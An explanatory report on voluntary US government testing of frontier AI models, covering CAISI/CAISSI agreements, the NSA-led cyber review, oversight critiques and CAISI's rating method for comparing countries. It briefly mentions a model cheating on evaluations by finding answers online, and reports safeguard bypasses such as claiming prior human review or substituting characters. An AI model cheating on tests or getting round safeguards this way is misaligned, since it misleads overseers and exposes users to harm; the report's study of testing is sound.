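# Voluntary Government Testing of Frontier AI Models and the Comparison of National Capabilities

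## What voluntary testing arrangements are and how they began

In voluntary government testing, companies that build frontier AI models let a public body examine those models, often before release, although no law requires it. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering chemistry questions and drafting letters, so not even its developer can list everything it can do without testing it.

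In the United States, a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency responsible for measurement and technical standards, does this work. The unit has had three names since 2023: the US AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It was set up to look for dangers in AI, and is now also meant to tell the government how American AI compares with that of rival countries.

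In ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the reporter Garance Burke contrasts AI testing with car safety testing. The federal road safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards that carmakers have to meet. CAISI sets no binding standards and cannot keep a model off the market because of a bad result.

### What an evaluation measures

An evaluation is a set of tasks that a model attempts under fixed conditions, with a rule for scoring the results. In a simple cyber evaluation, the tester gives the model a program with a known flaw, some tools, a limit on time or money, and an instruction to break in. If the tester does this with 50 programs and the model breaks into 30 of them, its score is 60%.

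That figure depends on the whole set-up, not only the model. Better tools or a bigger budget may raise it, and a model that refuses to help with hacking will score near zero on tasks it could do. A low score is therefore fairly weak evidence that a model lacks a capability. High scores are more reliable, unless the model cheated, for example by finding the answers online.

Testing covers more than success rates on set tasks. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes teams that test whether an outsider can hijack an AI agent (a model that takes actions on a user's behalf) and whether a user can talk a model out of its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests. The teams' work also includes uplift studies, which measure how much more people get done with an AI system than without it. Uplift is probably the closest measure to what a government worries about, since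 a model that can recite textbook virology may not make anyone better at virology. Uplift studies are also slow because they need human volunteers.

### Where the model runs

How much a tester can learn depends a good deal on whose computers run the model. In the simplest arrangement, the tester uses an online interface to send questions to the developer's machines and read the replies, as any paying customer does. This is cheap and quick to set up. But the model's safeguards normally stay on, and the developer could alter the model during the test without the tester noticing. The developer may also be able to read the questions, which matters to a government whose best questions about weapons are secret.

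Testing on the developer's own systems gives the tester more access. The model still never leaves the company, but the tester can use a version that customers cannot, perhaps one with its safeguards switched off or one that has not finished training. The company may also let the tester see the model's intermediate reasoning. The tester still relies on the company for hardware, technical help, and an assurance that the tested version resembles the one it will sell.

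A tester who has the model's weights needs much less help from the company. The weights are the numbers, billions or more, that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. With a copy and enough hardware, a tester can run the model on a classified network with no outside connection, retrain it to stop refusing requests, or repeat a test a year later on exactly the same model. But the copy could also be stolen from the tester, which gives a company whose main asset is its weights a strong reason not to share them.

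Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, in June 2026, and NIST lists CAISI assessments of it and of DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. CAISI needed no agreement with either company. The American government can therefore examine Chinese open-weight models without permission, but it relies on the voluntary cooperation of American companies to examine their unreleased models. It has no access to models that Chinese developers keep private.

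### The exchange

The developer gives the government access to its models in exchange for expertise and feedback. Some of that expertise, such as knowledge of nuclear weapons design, would be hard for a private company to hire or unlawful for it to hold. The testers tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides what to do about it.

The government also learns how its country's AI capabilities compare with those of other countries, and it can learn this before the public does. In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported more than 40 completed evaluations, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased.

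In May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the idea as a place where people could ask whether someone had checked a model and whether it was safe. He added, "we're not going to regulate it," according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

### From Bletchley to CAISSI

The arrangements go back to the autumn of 2023. On October 30, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023), which opens with a list of harms that irresponsible use of AI could cause or worsen, including fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, lost jobs and risks to national security. The list also says that AI could stifle domestic competition, but it does not mention a race between countries.

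Two days later the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute that week, the first two of their kind. A group of governments and leading AI companies also backed a plan for governments to test new models before and after release. China signed the summit's general declaration but was not part of the testing plan.

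The American institute announced its first formal agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on August 29, 2024. Each company agreed to give the institute access to its major new models before and after release. The institute agreed to work with the companies on measuring and reducing risks, and to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart. According to the online reference entry *US AI Safety Institute*, the two governments' first joint test was of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The testers compared it only with other American models.

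When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he revoked Biden's order, and for some months the institute's future was unclear. The administration left it out of that winter's AI summit in Paris, and it narrowly escaped deep staff cuts. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* reported on a draft announcement that gave the institute that name and largely the same responsibilities as before. On June 3, the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped the word "safety".

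Opinions differed on how much had changed besides the name. A statement in MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name." That seems about right as a description of the daily work. The center stayed inside NIST, kept making voluntary agreements and kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, which the institute had been doing under Biden.

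The stated purpose changed more. PubKGroup's trade summary, *Commerce Rebrands Its AI Safety Institute*, described the old office's purpose as understanding the risks of AI systems and offering guidance on reducing them. The Department of Commerce gave the renamed center six duties, several of which concerned other countries. Staff were to assess the capabilities of American and "adversary" systems, look for backdoors and foreign influence in the adversaries' products, and oppose what the department considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The department told the center to focus its safety work on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These examples did not include bias and disinformation, which had been on Biden's list.

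The third name, CAISSI, came from an order Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where they used to write "artificial intelligence". NIST had put "CAISSI" on its careers page by the next day, and the press was using the name by October 12, as in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

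The order defines "SI" the way federal law already defined artificial intelligence, roughly as any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. In the AI industry, superintelligence usually means a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). When NIST writes that CAISSI evaluates "SI systems", it means AI systems, and the new name does not imply that anyone has built a superintelligence in the industry's sense. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

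The 2026 renaming hardly changed the center's mission. NIST's page for the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) lists the same six duties as the 2025 text, in nearly the same words. CAISSI is to assess the "capabilities of U.S. and adversary SI systems", the adoption of foreign systems, and "the state of international SI competition". The 2025 text had "AI" instead of "SI" in that last phrase. The turn toward comparing countries therefore dates from June 2025.

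Testing also remained voluntary through these changes. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026, directs agencies to work with the private sector on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

CAISI is very small given its duties. ABC News reported in November 2026 that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It also had no permanent leader at the time. One director had lasted days and the next a few months, and the head of NIST was filling in.

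### Three uses for one test

In its May 2026 announcement, NIST listed several purposes for the agreements, including voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding of AI capabilities and international competition. One test could therefore be used to improve a product and rank countries, as well as for the older purpose of finding dangers, though these three uses are less compatible than that list suggests.

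Suppose a model breaks into 60% of the programs in a cyber evaluation. An official looking for dangers wants to know what that means in absolute terms, for instance whether an unskilled criminal could now do what used to take an expert. Other models' scores hardly matter for this purpose. The official needs to know the worst case, so the testers should remove the safeguards, supply the best tools they have and keep trying until the model's results stop improving.

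The developer's engineers have little use for the 60%. They want the transcripts, which show which request got past the filters, how it was worded, and at which step it got through. The more detail the testers share, the better the engineers can fix the problem. But once a developer has seen the tasks, a later model may do well on them because the developer trained it on similar ones, which would make the test less useful for the other two uses.

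To rank countries by their AI models, testers have to give every model the same tasks, tools and budget, and keep the tasks secret so that no model has been trained on them. If testers spend three weeks getting the best performance out of an American model and an afternoon on a Chinese one, they may learn something about how dangerous the American model is, but they cannot fairly compare the two scores.

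An official looking for dangers would also see a jump in a model's hacking ability as a warning, while one tracking the competition with China would see it as a sign of national strength. At CAISI, the same person may well do both jobs. According to NIST's careers page, a single team, Frontier Assessment, evaluates unreleased models with their developers, compares American systems with foreign ones, and briefs the rest of the government on the results.

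## What developers provide and how a test proceeds

An American developer can now give the government an unreleased model in two ways. It can give the model to CAISSI under an access agreement, a voluntary written arrangement that sets the terms of testing. Under Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, it can also give the model to a group of agencies in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence service, has the final say. CAISSI tests for several kinds of danger, while the NSA process covers only hacking ability and is much newer.

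### What the agreements provide

CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. NIST described them in a five-paragraph announcement that did not include their text. According to the announcement, the new agreements build on earlier partnerships, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The announcement does not name the earlier partners, but SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) identifies them as OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that had signed in 2024.

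NIST did not explain what changed in the renegotiated versions. The secretary's directives are presumably the six duties of June 2025. Several of those duties concern foreign competitors, so one guess is that the new terms give CAISI more freedom to use results to compare countries.

SecureWorld overstated participation when it concluded that every major American frontier developer was taking part. Hale (2026) reported in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House was still pressing Meta to join seven weeks later.

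The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release and do other research with the companies. Testing after release is useful even when the earlier test went well, because companies keep updating released models and users find unforeseen ways around the safeguards.

According to NIST, developers "frequently" provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements evidently allow this, but nothing in the announcement suggests that they require it.

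The agreements also support testing in classified settings, where the government can use its secret questions about weapons. NIST did not say whether companies hand over copies of their weights for these tests. Companies might instead keep the weights and set aside machines of their own that meet the rules for classified work.

CAISI convenes the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of national security experts from different agencies, to help with testing. Evaluators from across the government may take part in a test, and they give feedback through the taskforce. CAISI needs their help because it is a small office of measurement specialists. If a model answers a question about weapons chemistry with a long procedure, someone has to judge whether the procedure would work, and few people with that expertise work at a standards agency.

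NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations is hard to interpret. NIST did not say how many were of unreleased models, and the total seems to mix tests done before release with tests done after it. SecureWorld argued that people should judge CAISI by whether its assessments change what companies release and how they release it, rather than by the number of models it has tested. The figure is nearly useless by that standard, because NIST did not say how many evaluations led a developer to change something.

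The announcement also gives no notice period, minimum testing time or definition of the models covered. It does not explain who chooses the version to be tested, how long CAISI keeps access, or how either side can end the agreement. NIST wrote that the drafters had built in flexibility to let CAISI respond quickly to advances in AI, so the agreements themselves may fix few of these terms. The 2024 agreements were no more open. According to the Congressional Research Service, they did not provide for public transparency about testing.

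### One model, from notice to release

Suppose a developer with an agreement has nearly finished training a model and plans to release it on October 1. Few terms are public, so some of this account is inferred from what each party controls.

The developer has to start the process, because CAISI may not know that the model exists. The 2024 agreements covered "major new models", and in practice the company is the first to judge whether a model is major. A modest update might not seem to qualify, even if it makes a model much better at using hacking tools. The company also chooses when to notify CAISI. If it plans to release a model on October 1, notice on September 1 gives the testers a month, while notice on September 24 gives them a week, and no published term obliges the company to postpone the release. CAISI could finish its tests after the release, since the agreements cover that too,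 but customers would already have access to any dangerous capabilities the tests were meant to find.

Next the developer provides access, through an online interface, on its own systems or by handing over the weights. The company controls all three, so CAISI can ask for more access but cannot require it. Even an ordinary limit on how many runs can happen at once may leave a test unfinished. Suppose testers try each of the 50 programs in the cyber evaluation 20 times, for a total of 1,000 runs, and each run takes two hours. If the company's system allows ten runs at once, the full set takes 200 hours, or a little over eight days. If it allows only five, the set takes nearly 17 days, and a tester with one week will complete less than half of it.

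The two sides then need to agree on which safeguards are on. A thorough test needs to cover both the version meant for customers and a version without safeguards. Suppose the customer version breaks into four of the 50 programs (8%), because it refuses to attempt most of them, and the version without safeguards breaks into 30 (60%). The first score measures how much help someone would get by simply asking, and the second measures what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. To find out how hard it is to get past them, the testers have to attack the customer version's safeguards, which is called red-teaming.

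NIST's wording suggests that the developer decides which versions to provide. If it provides only the customer version, the testers have to get around the model's refusals before they can measure anything else, and they may never reach its full ability. If it provides only a version without safeguards, they learn nothing about how well the product is protected. A version with "reduced" safeguards falls in between, and the testers should count its refusals separately from its failures.

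CAISSI and the specialists from other agencies choose and run the tasks. Their main trade-off is between the number of tasks and the number of attempts at each. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of breaking into any given program on a single attempt, and that attempts are independent. Its chance of succeeding at least once in *n* attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which is 10% for one attempt, 41% for five and 88% for twenty. Testers would expect the model to break into about five of the 50 programs with one attempt at each, and about 44 with twenty. An attacker can usually keep trying, so the higher figure is closer to the real danger. When time runs short, testers have to cut attempts or tasks, which makes them more likely to miss something.

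After the test, CAISI tells the developer what it found. CAISI probably decides how much to share, within the rules on classified information. Under those rules, testers might be free to tell a company that its model gave useful help on a classified weapons question, but not which question or which part of the answer was useful. An engineer without a security clearance would then know that there was a problem but have little idea where to look.

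The developer decides whether to change the product. SecureWorld, drawing on Reuters' reporting, describes a case in which testing showed that a user could get past the safeguards on Anthropic's models by claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, or by substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed both weaknesses. Flaws in safeguards are probably the easiest kind to repair. Removing an ability such as finding flaws in software is much harder, because the same ability makes a model good at ordinary programming.

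If the company changes the model on September 28, the version it releases on October 1 will not be the one the government tested, and the public terms do not require a second test.

The developer also decides whether to release the model, and CAISI cannot block a release. Other parts of the government may be able to. In June 2026, officials used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market temporarily.

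### The route through the NSA

In the May 2026 announcement, NIST called CAISI the industry's primary point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI. Four weeks later Trump signed an order that set up a separate testing process and did not mention CAISI. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) reported that its questions about this went unanswered.

Section 3 of the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) assigns the work to the Treasury, the Department of War acting through the NSA, and the Department of Homeland Security acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. They had 60 days and were required to consult the director of NIST, among others. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's commentary, calls it notable that an intelligence agency makes the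 final determination instead of a civilian body such as NIST.

The agencies' first task was to build a classified benchmarking process, a secret set of tests that measures how well a model can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold that a model must pass to be a "covered frontier model". Only cyber ability counts, so a model that could give dangerous help with biology but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

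The order is slightly unclear about what the NSA's director decides. It tells the agencies to "determine the threshold" for designating a model, and then gives "such a determination" to the director, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold. Most commentators think the director also designates particular models, which seems the more practical reading, since somebody has to do it and the order names nobody else.

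The agencies' second task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. It has three parts, which would normally happen in order. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government also choose together which partners get this early access. The Congressional Research Service gives companies that run critical infrastructure as an example.

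Trusted partners are included for defensive reasons. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help a bank repair its own systems, provided the bank gets it before criminals do. Section 2 of the order supports the same plan by setting up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to check reported software flaws and coordinate fixes. It also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Access under Section 3 therefore lets the government measure a model and also begins the model's staged release.

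The order requires protection for whatever the developer hands over, including safeguards against insider leaks, protection of intellectual property, and limits on use and disclosure. The Congressional Research Service expects that, besides providing a model, participants could face more probing questions about its design, its training data and the results of their own red-teaming. It also warns that a government store of such details would be an attractive target for hackers.

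The testing period may also be too short. The longest period in the order is 30 days, with no minimum and no procedure for extending it if testers find something worrying shortly before it ends. The Congressional Research Service says the scheme might fail if reviews are too short to identify the risks, if major developers decline to take part, or if the definition of covered models is too narrow. The order also has no provision for disagreements between the government and the developer about a trusted partner, so the developer could presumably leave the framework and sell to any customer it chose.

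It could do so because, under the section's last clause, nothing in Section 3 authorizes a mandatory system of licences, permits or advance clearance for developing or releasing AI models. In early May, before the order was signed, the administration had been considering a mandatory review, according to a New York Times story that SecureWorld cites. The clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and leaves export controls and every other existing power unchanged. Section 5 adds that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a company that wants a remedy for a leak would have to find one elsewhere, perhaps in a contract.

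### What the 30 days count toward

The 30 days in the order are the length of the government's access to a model before its release to trusted partners. Many accounts get this wrong. Breaking Defense (2026) described early access "for 30 days prior to publication". Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, treated the period as a deadline, writing that developers have up to 30 days to submit models to the government before public release.

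The difference affects who sees the model first. Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to several banks and power companies on October 1 and to the public on November 1. Under the order, the government could get access as early as September 1, a month before the banks and power companies. If the 30 days were instead counted back from the public release, the government would get access on October 2, a day after they do. That would defeat much of the purpose, because the government is supposed to help choose who gets the model after it does.

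The misreading also makes the possible delay look shorter than it is. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) expect the access period to lead to a limited release to trusted partners rather than an immediate public release. The order sets no length for this middle stage, so it could last a weekend or half a year. A company planning a launch would have to allow for it on top of the 30 days.

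### How the two routes compare

| | CAISSI agreements | Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead agency | CAISSI, in the Commerce Department, with specialists from other agencies | Treasury, NSA and CISA, with the final determination left to the NSA's director |
| Subjects tested | National security risks, including cyber, biological and chemical ones | Advanced cyber capabilities only |
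| Timing | Before and after public release, with no published notice period | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
| Legal force | Voluntary agreement, with no power to block a release | Voluntary framework, with a clause ruling out licensing under Section 3 |
| What the developer learns | Findings about capabilities and weak safeguards, which it can use to improve the product | Whether the model is covered, plus benchmark assessments "as appropriate" |

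A developer who wants to improve a product will probably get more from CAISI than from the NSA, whose process may give it little more than a yes or no. The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers when the agencies consider it appropriate, but they have an obvious reason to withhold detailed results from a secret hacking test.

The routes overlap, since CAISI also tests for hacking ability. A company with a strong cyber model could give it to two groups of testers in the same month. After an August briefing for companies, Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* reported that the White House was still working out what NIST and CISA would do in the new process.

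The White House has become more involved with CAISSI. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report by The Information that Lutnick had invited two White House officials about six months earlier to help manage the center: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Under the plan Reuters described, three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to them. *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by PBS News in November, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Section 3 also requires the NSA's director to consult the holders of Kratsios's and Cairncross's posts. Their involvement in both routes might reduce the duplication, but it also makes CAISSI less of an independent check on the NSA process than the separate agencies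 in the table would suggest.

### Who checks the NSA's threshold

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that Section 3 lets the NSA's director both set the standard for covered models and decide which models meet it. The federation, a research and advocacy group, calls this "a concentration of authority with no outside validation". It worries mainly that a badly designed benchmark could score a dangerous model below the threshold or a harmless one above it, and that no outside expert would be able to notice.

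The federation proposes using assessors from federally funded research and development centers, which are private or university-run organizations that work for the government under long-term contracts. It names four candidates, including MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. The Department of Defense would designate qualified centers as third-party assessors, and federal agencies with the necessary clearances would still make the final decision. The proposal is modeled on FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which outside assessors examine a service before officials authorize it.

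This would answer part of the objection, because the centers have secure buildings and knowledgeable staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The federation admits that another layer of review would take time and resources but thinks this is manageable, since the centers already have government contracts. It says less about the centers' dependence on the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and already funds the centers. An assessor in that position can catch a technical error but may be less willing to tell an important client that its threshold is in the wrong place.

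The federation also wants NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, to publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. This half of the proposal looks easier to adopt because a list of qualifications for banks and utilities would reveal nothing about the secret tests. A company the government turned down could also at least see which requirement it had missed.

### The framework since August 2026

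*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) quotes a White House official as saying the administration finished the framework on time. The White House would not say who had seen it or when companies would start using it. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the official also gave no immediate details about the measures testers would use or how they would report results.

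White House staff briefed companies on August 4. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies among those attending, and Campus Technology adds Google. The White House announced no agreements afterwards, and Campus Technology found that no participant had publicly described one. Attendance does not show that a company joined, so the public record gives no firm basis for calling any company a member, although some may have joined without announcing it.

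Forlini reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on July 9, and that Google announced on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Both cases came before the framework's August 1 deadline, so they are weak evidence about who has joined it. They may be a good guide to how it works, because Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror the evaluations already under way.

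The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), but the press has reported a few details. Campus Technology, citing Politico, wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had reviewed a draft and sent joint comments. The companies wanted to keep running A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions of a model by giving them to different groups, without government interference during development. The White House agreed. But Semafor reported on the day of the briefing that the same companies had not yet seen details of the framework. Both reports could be right if the companies had seen an early draft but not the final text.

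The concession on A/B tests matters because a company may try dozens of versions before choosing one, and a rule that gave the government up to 30 days with each would make ordinary development impossible. But if a test includes members of the public, they will be using a version of the model before the government has examined it. How the framework handles that case is not public.

The framework also reportedly excludes open models and covers only proprietary ones with the most advanced cyber capabilities. For the purpose of Section 3, this seems backwards, because a test before release is more useful for an open-weight model than for a closed one. A company that finds a problem in a model on its own servers can change or withdraw the model, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The exclusion has some logic, because anyone can test an open-weight model after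 its release, but it may not last. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) reports that officials and companies discussed open-source models at the August meetings.

On August 3, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain which agencies would decide whether a model was a national security risk, whether independent experts would take part, and how a developer could appeal. Section 3 provides for no appeal.

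On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord that is separate from the framework. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of company controls: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the board. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later coverage lists as SpaceX. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISSI, did not sign.

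The accord's auditors work for the companies. In *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, Stan (2026) reported on December 6 that the six companies had agreed to hire the auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The companies set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

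## How test scores become a measure of national standing

An official who wants to know how far China is behind the United States needs results from dozens of models and a way to combine them into one figure, whereas an auditor can check one company's controls without looking at any other company. CAISI uses the capability lag, which is the time between one country's models reaching a measured level of capability and another country's models reaching it. In its May 2026 evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months.

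To estimate how many months apart two countries' AI models are, CAISI chooses a set of benchmarks, decides how much text each model may use and which agent software it runs in, and runs the models. It uses a statistical method to convert the results into one rating per model. Finally, it plots the ratings of each country's best models against their release dates, fits a trend line for each country, and measures the gap between the lines in months.

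### Choosing the tests and fixing the conditions

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, covering hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not drop one because of an inconvenient result. The chart comparing the countries over time drew on 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

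A bigger budget can raise a score, so CAISI gives every model the same budget, measured in weighted tokens. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (July 2026), each token the model writes counts in full, each token of distinct input counts as 23% of a token, and each token of total input, including repeats, adds 2%. The repeats matter because an agent typically rereads its whole history at each step.

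Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 300,000 distinct ones, but its total input, including rereading, is 10 million. Its weighted use is 200,000 for output, 69,000 for distinct input and 200,000 for total input, or 469,000 in all. That is just within the budget of 500,000 that CAISI sets for SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs. The budget for the hacking challenges is one million.

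CAISI tests every model with the same simple agent software, or scaffold, which passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the results. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffold and budget. The lower scores hardly affect a ranking if every model loses about the same amount. But a model trained to work with a particular set of tools may lose more than the others, and a common scaffold would then understate its ability.

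### The one-parameter model

CAISI compares models using an approach based on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. The method uses right and wrong answers to estimate the test takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Averaging each model's percentages would be misleading because models from 2024 and 2026 mostly took different tests, and 60% on a hard test may be a better result than 90% on an easy one.

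The raw material is a table with a row for each AI model, a column for each task, and the result in each cell. The Stanford AIMS Lab, in its teaching material on AI measurement, calls this a response matrix. CAISI fits the following formula to it:

*p* = σ(θ − δ)

Here *p* is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's ability, and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The logistic function σ (sigma), defined as σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) with e about 2.718, turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it, since σ(0) = ½. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%, and if it is one unit lower, 27%.

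The formula is easier to work with in odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 75% chance of success means odds of 75/25, or 3. Under the formula, the odds equal e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in their abilities, because the task's difficulty cancels out. The method therefore assumes that a stronger model's odds exceed a weaker model's by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

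A computer fits the formula by searching for the abilities and difficulties that best match the results in the table. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. Nobody has to judge beforehand how hard a task is, which helps because human judgments can be a poor guide to what is hard for a model. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of a February 2026 publication on evaluation statistics, the difficulty labels that question writers gave to a set of science questions were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for 22 language models.

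Two models can also get comparable ratings without taking the same tests if results from other models can be used to compare the tests' difficulty, for instance when a third model has taken both sets. This lets CAISI keep older benchmarks in the calculation after it stops running them on new models.

The "one parameter" is difficulty, the only thing the method estimates about a task. Some tasks separate strong models from weak ones sharply, while on others success depends more on luck, and the one-parameter version treats both kinds alike. It also does not account for guessing, even though a weak model will get some multiple-choice questions right by chance. The research group Epoch AI bases its own capability index on a version that also estimates how sharply each benchmark separates models. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well.

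### From ability to points

CAISI converts abilities into points and calls the result an Elo rating, after the system that ranks chess players. A 400-point difference means a tenfold difference in the odds of success on a task. For a difference of *D* points, the odds ratio is 10^(*D*/400), so 200 points gives about 3.2, which the May evaluation rounds to 3.

A 200-point difference means that the stronger model has about three times the odds of solving a task, which is easy to confuse with three times the probability. Digital Today, a Korean technology site, explained the difference as making a task three times more likely to be solved. That is roughly right for very hard tasks, but if the weaker model solves a task half the time, tripling the odds from 1 to 3 raises the chance of success to 75%.

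Only differences between ratings are meaningful. Adding 500 points to every model and every task would leave the predictions unchanged, so a rating of 800 does not correspond to any fixed level of skill. For the same reason, model ratings from different reports can be compared directly only if CAISI has kept the scale fixed between them.

In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a rating of 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had 800. That 460-point difference means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times DeepSeek's, since 10^(460/400) is about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, its odds are 1 and DeepSeek's are about 1/14, which is a 7% chance. On an easy task that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, DeepSeek would still succeed about 88% of the time.

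CAISI gave each rating a 95% confidence interval of 28 points either way. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the difference between the ratings is uncertain by about 40 points either way, and the odds ratio could be from 11 to 18.

That range may still be too narrow for what an official wants to know. *New Report* distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The second is more uncertain because the evaluator might have drawn a different set of questions, so two models can differ clearly on a benchmark but not on the wider population. A comparison of countries needs the second kind, since 285 particular hacking puzzles matter only as evidence of how well a model handles similar ones. CAISI does not explain which kind of uncertainty its 28 points cover. They almost certainly leave out the uncertainty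 from the choice of benchmarks.

### Why single tests show a smaller gap

The 14-fold ratio does not appear in CAISI's table of scores. The last column below divides GPT-5.5's odds of success by DeepSeek's, using CAISI's published rounded percentages.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 32% | 5.2 |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 74% | 1.5 |
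| Software engineering | PortBench | 78% | 44% | 4.5 |
| Natural science | FrontierScience | 79% | 74% | 1.3 |
| Natural science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 90% | 2.7 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 46% | 4.4 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 97% | undefined |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 1.0 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 96% | 4.1 |

The largest calculable ratio is about 5, on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 challenges in which the model has to break into a program and find a hidden string of text. Much of the difference from 14 arises because the formula applies to single tasks, while a benchmark score is an average over tasks of very different difficulty.

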